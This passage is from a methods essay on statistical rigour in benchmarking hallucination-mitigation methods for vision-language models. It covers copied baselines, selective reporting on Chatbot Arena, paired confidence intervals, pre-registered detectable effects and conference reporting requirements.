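On LLaVA-1.5, HALC's gain in the later paper is half the gain reported in the original HALC paper. On MiniGPT-4, the original paper's score of 17.8 would put HALC ahead of CIPHER, which scored 18.5 (lower is better). Both sets of scores could be right, because the photographs and model versions may differ and HALC's developers had more reason to tune it well. But the ranking depends on which set a paper uses.

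Copying scores from another paper also makes a paired comparison impossible unless both papers used the same photographs. On LLaVA-1.5, CIPHER has a CHAIR-S of 13.05, which is better than Nullu's 15.20. If the two methods described different sets of 1,500 photographs, this 2.15-point difference has a standard error of about 1.3 points and a p-value of about 0.09. Dastmalchi and colleagues also chose one of CIPHER's settings separately for each model, and for LLaVA-1.5 they compared five values using CHAIR itself. CIPHER also leads Nullu by two to three points on the other two models, which makes luck a less likely explanation. Its 7.35-point gain over greedy decoding is too large to be explained by the choice among five values.

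These cases show that test-set tuning and baseline reuse occur, but not how common they are. No published audit appears to have traced copied baselines through the hallucination literature.

The closest equivalent comes from graph machine learning, which deals with networks such as molecules and citations. In *A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning*, Ritzert (2026) used language models to extract 27,723 results from 885 papers. In 67.1% of the papers analyzed, at least one method's score was significantly worse than a score another paper had already reported for it. Some of this gap is a selection effect, because the best of many published scores is partly due to luck. Ritzert also did not correct for multiple comparisons, and the collected results may come from incompatible experiments. Even so, the problem was less common on a group of datasets with a maintained public leaderboard,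 where researchers can easily look up the best results.

### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

The best-documented case of selective reporting in AI evaluation involves Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two anonymous models' answers and vote for the better one. A statistical model turns the votes into a score for each model. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that companies could test several unreleased variants privately and publish the score of only one. They counted 27 private variants from Meta before Llama 4's release, and ten from Google. The paper's conference version adds that the provider with 27 variants then published a model that ranked second.

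Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B to the leaderboard to measure the effect of luck. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard.

LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, disputes the size of the effect in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, noting that the identical copies' confidence intervals overlap. They do, but publishing only the highest score still inflates the result, because random variation makes some copies score higher than others. Each interval is about ±21 points, which implies a standard error of about 11. Publishing the better of two identical copies would then add about six points on average, and publishing the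 best of 27 would add about 20.

LMArena estimates a gain of only about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, and argues that this gain disappears as new votes arrive. It also rejects Singh and colleagues' simulation, which suggested a gain of 100 points, because they chose the variance arbitrarily. Their paper also describes the result inconsistently, as about 100 points for 10 variants in one place and 50 points for 20 variants in another. The test with identical copies is better evidence than the simulation.

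The April 2026 policy in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* still allows companies to test several variants, but a score remains preliminary until the released model has collected enough fresh votes. These votes gradually remove the effect of luck on the chosen variant's score, while any real advantage remains. POPE has no such correction because it uses a fixed set of photographs.

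### How often papers report uncertainty

No survey appears to have counted how many hallucination-mitigation papers report confidence intervals, several seeds or significance tests, but surveys of related research give a rough idea. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 papers that introduced benchmarks for language models and found that only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Anand's audit found a higher share, but it counted any kind of uncertainty. *A Tale of Two Error Categories* (2026) reviews 67 papers on measuring models' uncertainty, but focuses on how they define and score correct answers.

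*We need to talk about random seeds* (Bethard, 2022) examined 85 language-research papers and found risky uses of random seeds in more than half. According to *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025), researchers in 24 of them used a single fixed seed. Bethard recommends tuning the seed like any other setting, but this is safe only if researchers don't tune it on the test questions.

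Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research*, used language models to analyze 56,800 papers from five leading conferences. Between 2014 and 2024, the share of empirical papers with both public code and public data rose from 11% to 64%. The researchers tracked seven practices, none of which concerns error bars or significance tests. Public code lets others reproduce a published score, but it may not show that the score was the best of several results.

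Some conferences give authors a checklist with a question about statistical significance, and three papers on hallucination show how much the responses vary. *HALMES* (2026) answers "No" and explains that it has no error bars, confidence intervals or tests. *Seeing Through the Chain* (2026) answers "Yes" but justifies this with an analysis of different settings, which doesn't measure random error. Chen and colleagues, who tested whether hallucination detectors rely on word position, cite 95% confidence intervals and repeated sampling with several seeds.

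## Reporting rules for comparing methods

Researchers could measure or remove many of these errors by reporting more about experiments they already run. Several papers from 2026 propose rules for this, mostly for language models in general rather than for hallucination.

### Results for individual questions

Accuracy totals alone often can't show whether a gain is significant. Miller recommends publishing the difference between two models' scores, its standard error and the correlation between the scores. A reader who knows the correlation can calculate the paired standard error from the two ordinary ones. In the earlier POPE example, the correlation is 0.73, which is why pairing nearly halves the standard error of the gain.

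A file with every answer is even more useful, because readers can cluster the results by photograph or regrade them with better labels. The checklist in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) includes such a file so that third parties can check a comparison. Summary figures are a poor substitute and can be incomplete. In the files released with *HALLMARK* (2026), a benchmark of invented citations, the fields for the overall confidence intervals are empty, so readers have to recalculate them from the individual entries.

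The file should also include failures, such as answers the judge could not grade. Khoeurn, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *MARO*, compared their system for answering questions about Korean policy reports with a simpler one. In one experiment, the judge failed to grade 5 of 600 answers, all from their own system. They recalculated the result with the lowest and the highest possible grades for these answers, and the interval for the difference between the systems included zero both times.

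Confidence intervals also have to account for questions that share an image. Bendre and colleagues did this by resampling whole images 10,000 times. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), Messing found that typical evaluation software reports standard errors that are 40% to 60% too small. With standard errors that small, a nominal 95% interval would contain the true score only 57% to 76% of the time.

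Charts can mislead even when the standard errors are right. *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors* criticizes the common practice of drawing error bars that extend one standard error on each side of a score. If two scores have equal and independent errors, these bars stop overlapping when the p-value for the difference is about 0.16.

Following these rules takes almost no computing time. The main objection is that a narrow interval can give false confidence, because it doesn't account for a weak baseline or wrong labels.

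### A detectable effect declared in advance

Zhuang, Li and Fan (2026) propose in *Pre-Registering the Detectable Effect* that researchers work out what a test can detect before they run it. They study quantization, which compresses a model by storing its weights in fewer bits. Papers in this field often conclude that a 4-bit model "preserves" accuracy, even though the test may have been too small to detect a loss. The same approach works for comparing any two methods tested on the same questions.

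Let ρ be the share of questions that exactly one method gets right, and let δ be the true difference in accuracy. The variance of the difference on one question is ρ − δ². Zhuang and colleagues leave out δ² because it is usually tiny. Omitting it gives the earlier formula for the minimum detectable effect, with ρ in place of d.

Leaving out δ² makes the result slightly too large, by less than 0.1 points with 500 questions and a ρ of 10%. The formula assumes independent questions and a model that always gives the same answer to the same prompt. These are the numbers of questions needed:

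| Share of answers that change in correctness | To detect 0.5 points | 1 point | 3 points | 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 15,680 | 3,920 | 436 | 157 |
| 10% | 31,360 | 7,840 | 871 | 314 |
| 20% | 62,720 | 15,680 | 1,742 | 627 |

Researchers fill in a five-line template before the experiment:

1. The set of questions the result will cover, and its size.
2. The significance level and power, usually 5% and 80%.
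3. An upper limit for ρ, with a reason for choosing it.
4. The resulting minimum detectable effect.
5. A commitment to keep every answer, to publish how many questions only one of the two methods got right, and to revise line 4 if ρ turns out higher than the limit.

In the last step, Zhuang and colleagues calculate a 95% Wilson interval around the observed ρ. If the upper end exceeds the limit, they use it to recalculate the detectable effect. The limit therefore needs to be somewhat higher than the expected ρ, because a team that set it at exactly the true value would have to revise its plan about 97.5% of the time.

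Zhuang and colleagues' own pilot covered four models and four benchmarks, with 500 questions from each benchmark. The largest change was a 3.2-point loss for OPT-2.7B on WinoGrande, a test of what pronouns refer to. The minimum detectable effect is 4.0 points if ρ is 10% and 2.8 points if ρ is 5%. They couldn't tell which applied because they hadn't kept the individual answers, though their fifth line requires it.

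They recommend describing any effect below the minimum detectable effect as "not power-distinguishable at this sample size". This is too strict, because a smaller effect can still be statistically significant. For example, a loss of 3.2 points is a net loss of 16 correct answers out of 500. If 50 answers (10%) changed in correctness, McNemar's test gives a p-value of about 0.02, before any correction for the 16 comparisons in the pilot. It is better to describe the result with a confidence interval and use the minimum detectable effect for planning.

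The *Resolution Diagnostics* checklist has a similar problem. It treats a gap as supported if the test has enough questions to detect a gap of that size. Applied to an observed gap, this rule is just a stricter significance test. At 80% power, it requires a gap of at least 2.8 standard errors, which corresponds to a p-value of about 0.005 or lower.

### Tuning data and controls

Picking the best of several settings on the test questions inflates the reported gain. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026), an audit of language model judges, recommends that researchers who have tuned a method fix the expected direction or threshold in advance, then re-estimate the chosen comparison on data they set aside. The Association for Computational Linguistics' *Reproducibility Checklist* (2021) includes related questions about the range of settings tried, the number of runs and the tuning-set score corresponding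 to each test score. Researchers have also spent years choosing which ideas to pursue by their scores on the same 500 POPE photographs, and correcting for that requires new photographs because separate tuning data can't undo it.

Decoding methods also need controls. Plain greedy decoding often did better than the contrastive methods, and on LLaVA-1.5-7B, adding a constant to every "Yes" score often did too. Bendre and colleagues therefore recommend testing new methods against greedy decoding and against controls that use no information about the image. For yes/no questions, researchers should use the added constant as the control and choose its value on the tuning photographs. For captions, they should use the matched random noise described earlier, along with a run that applies only the plausibility constraint.

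Improvements under sampling are worth reporting because they have practical value for the many people who use sampling to get varied text. The greedy result should appear beside them, since a reader who only wants accuracy could switch to greedy decoding.

*A Calibrated Instrument* adds a check on the test procedure, which is to compare two sets of answers sampled from the same model. There is no true difference to find, so a procedure that often finds one is faulty.

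Yin and colleagues also want papers to report how many correct answers a method makes wrong. It helps to count these, and the wrong answers the method corrects, separately for present and absent objects. A reader can then use the four counts to calculate the change in accuracy, yes-rate, hallucinations and missed objects.

### Captions, labels and judges

Papers should report recall and caption length alongside CHAIR scores, so that readers can decide whether having fewer hallucinated objects is worth the real objects a caption leaves out.

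Corrected POPE labels exist only for the original 500 photographs, and checking thousands of new questions by hand would be slow. Comparing two methods takes far fewer checks, because when both give the same answer, they are either both right or both wrong. Only the questions they answer differently can affect the gain, which were 180 of the 3,000 in the earlier POPE example. The people checking shouldn't know which method gave which answer. Reporting results with both the original and corrected labels lets researchers emphasize the more favorable result, so they should name the main set of labels in advance.

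For benchmarks scored by a language model, Ayyagari proposes rerunning each judge at least five times, giving a confidence interval for the flip rate, and reporting results from more than one judge. Adding a second judge is probably more valuable than rerunning the first. Ayyagari listed 15 pairs of models in which evidence such as public leaderboards suggested that one was better. The expected order held for 12 pairs in every rerun of the main judge, but for only 8 with every judge that graded them.

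Rerunning the judge helps less on a small test. At a flip rate of 5%, five reruns would reduce the judge's random error on MMHal-Bench from 1.6 points to 0.7, but they would not reduce the larger error from having only 96 questions. Neither reruns nor a second judge can correct a bias that both judges share. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* recommends comparing judges with simple predictors that use only the words in an answer. If such a predictor agrees with people as well as the judge does, the judge's agreement with people is weak evidence that it checks the facts.

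### From plan to published sentence

Suppose a team wants to know whether a decoding method raises accuracy on adversarial POPE questions by one point. In a trial on tuning photographs, about 5% of answers change in correctness, so the team sets the limit for ρ at 6%. As in the earlier example, the test then needs about 4,700 independent questions, or about 7,060 with a design effect of 1.5.

One version of POPE is too small, and the three versions share photographs, so the team applies POPE's procedure to 1,200 new COCO photographs. This gives 7,200 questions and a minimum detectable effect of 0.99 points. Before running the test, it names accuracy against greedy decoding, with COCO's labels, as the main comparison. These are the results:

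| | Answers fixed | Answers broken | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object absent | 150 | 60 | 90 fewer false "Yes" answers |
| Object present | 78 | 96 | 18 more missed objects |
| All questions | 228 | 156 | 72 more correct answers |

The 384 changes are 5.3% of the questions, and the upper end of the Wilson interval is 5.9%, so the plan stands. The standard error of the gain is 0.27 points if the questions are independent and 0.33 with the design effect. For the final interval, the team would calculate the clustering from the data, but suppose that it comes out the same. The published result could then read:

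> On 7,200 adversarial POPE questions about 1,200 new photographs, the method raised accuracy from 87.0% with greedy decoding to 88.0%, a gain of 1.0 point (95% interval 0.3 to 1.7, clustered by photograph). It corrected 228 wrong answers and made 156 right answers wrong, with 90 fewer false "Yes" answers and 18 more missed objects. With corrected labels, the gain was 0.9 points. The method beat a constant shift tuned on other photographs by 0.8 points (0.1 to 1.5).

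If the method had fixed 212 answers and broken 172, the interval would include zero:

> Accuracy was 0.6 points higher than with greedy decoding (95% interval −0.1 to 1.2). This test does not establish an improvement, but a gain of about one point is still possible.

It would be wrong to write that the method has no effect. To claim that two methods are about equally good, researchers need to decide in advance how large a difference would matter, as *A Calibrated Instrument* does. If the team had set that threshold at one point, this result would not support the claim, because the interval extends to 1.2.

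Khoeurn and colleagues describe a result of this kind well. On a scale from 0 to 2, their system's answers scored 0.060 higher for correctness than the simpler system's, with an interval from −0.080 to 0.200. The difference was −0.010 when the judge saw only the answers and −0.118 when another language model wrote them. They conclude that the advantage in correctness "is not robust" and instead claim that their system's answers are more complete, with a gain of 0.226 (0.115 to 0.344).

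### What conferences and toolkits require in 2026

Conferences require much less than this. The *Main Track Handbook* (2026) of NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, makes a checklist mandatory, but authors can answer "no" to its questions. A copy of the NeurIPS *paper information checklist* page lists the cost of computing as an acceptable reason for leaving out error bars. Under NeurIPS's *Evaluations & Datasets 2026 Reviewing Guidelines* (2026), a "no" is typically not grounds for rejection.

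NeurIPS encourages authors to submit code in its main track. Its code guidelines cover training, evaluation and software dependencies, but not the model's individual answers. Its evaluations track requires code if the main contribution is a tool such as an evaluation toolkit. AISTATS, a conference on AI and statistics, requires a reproducibility checklist only in the final version of accepted papers. Medicine is stricter. Many journals now require authors to follow reporting guidelines, according to *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026).

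Software has made the statistics easier to compute. Version 0.6 of lmms-eval, a toolkit for testing vision-language models, added confidence intervals, clustered standard errors and paired t-tests, according to EvolvingLMMs-Lab's *Releases* page. The Python library *evalci* (2026) can correct for multiple comparisons across every pair of models, not only the pairs a researcher chooses to report. It prints the difference, confidence interval, p-value and number of questions on one line.

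Researchers using *evalci* still have to choose the right sample-size method. The library's standard formula treats the two models' answers as independent, but it also offers a simulation that allows for correlated answers. For accuracies of 87% and 88%, a formula that assumes independence gives about 17,100 questions, compared with 4,700 for the paired calculation.

### Cost, ritual and practical importance

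Most of the rules require little extra work, even for small research groups. The table uses the examples above and the earlier example of a fine-tuning method.

| Rule | Extra work |
|---|---|
| Clustered interval, fixed and broken answers | Saving the answers |
| Constant shift on POPE | Saving the "Yes" and "No" scores |
| Noise control for captions | Three more runs |
| Corrected labels | Checking about 400 questions |
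| Five reruns of two judges on MMHal-Bench | 1,920 gradings instead of 192 |
| Enough POPE questions to detect one point | 2.4 times as many answers |
| Enough captions to detect two points of CHAIR-S | About 3,900 instead of 500 |
| Enough training runs to detect one point on POPE | About ten per method |

Only the last two rules are likely to be a serious burden. A group that can't afford ten training runs can still publish a result from one, as long as it presents the result as preliminary. Computing cost is a fair reason to leave out error bars over training runs, but not error bars over questions.

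Another objection is that researchers will follow the rules as a ritual. Recht (2025), in *standard error of what now*, describes how the NeurIPS checklist had a single question about error bars in 2021 and a longer set of statistical requirements from 2023. Recht objects to the expansion but finds the original question reasonable, because many AI methods involve randomness and it is worth checking whether a result is stable. The concern is justified, since one of the hallucination papers described earlier answered "Yes" to a checklist question about significance and cited an analysis that didn't measure random error. Asking for the counts of fixed and broken answers would probably work better than asking whether a paper reports error bars, because readers can check the counts.

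A significant result may also be too small to matter. *HALLMARK* reports an interval of 0.001 to 0.035 for one difference between citation checkers, and notes that it excludes zero by less than the scores drifted when the researchers queried the same online models at different times. Papers should also state how much extra computation an improvement requires. Khoeurn and colleagues report that their full system needed at least 3.4 times as many calls to a language model as two simplified versions that produced similarly complete answers.

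### Repairing or replacing old benchmarks

Better statistics can't make a saturated benchmark useful. If removing a model's false "Yes" answers would raise its score by less than a point, as on the random version of POPE, testing on more photographs would measure that gain more precisely but wouldn't increase it.

Repairing a benchmark is still useful for checking past claims, because regraded results remain comparable with earlier work. A new benchmark has no earlier results to compare with and may have its own biases, as DASH-B does.

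For new methods, a harder test is usually better. If a method changed the correctness of 20% of answers, the minimum detectable effect on DASH-B's 2,682 questions would be 2.4 points. This is larger than on POPE, but the models make far more errors on DASH-B, so an effective method has much more room to improve accuracy. A paper could report both, with the harder test as the main result and the repaired POPE for comparison with older work.

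Researchers now have some incentive to do this work. The NeurIPS evaluations track accepts benchmark redesigns and studies of saturation, and doesn't require them to beat a baseline. The main track has a category for negative results, although the organizers say they expect the bar for acceptance to be high.
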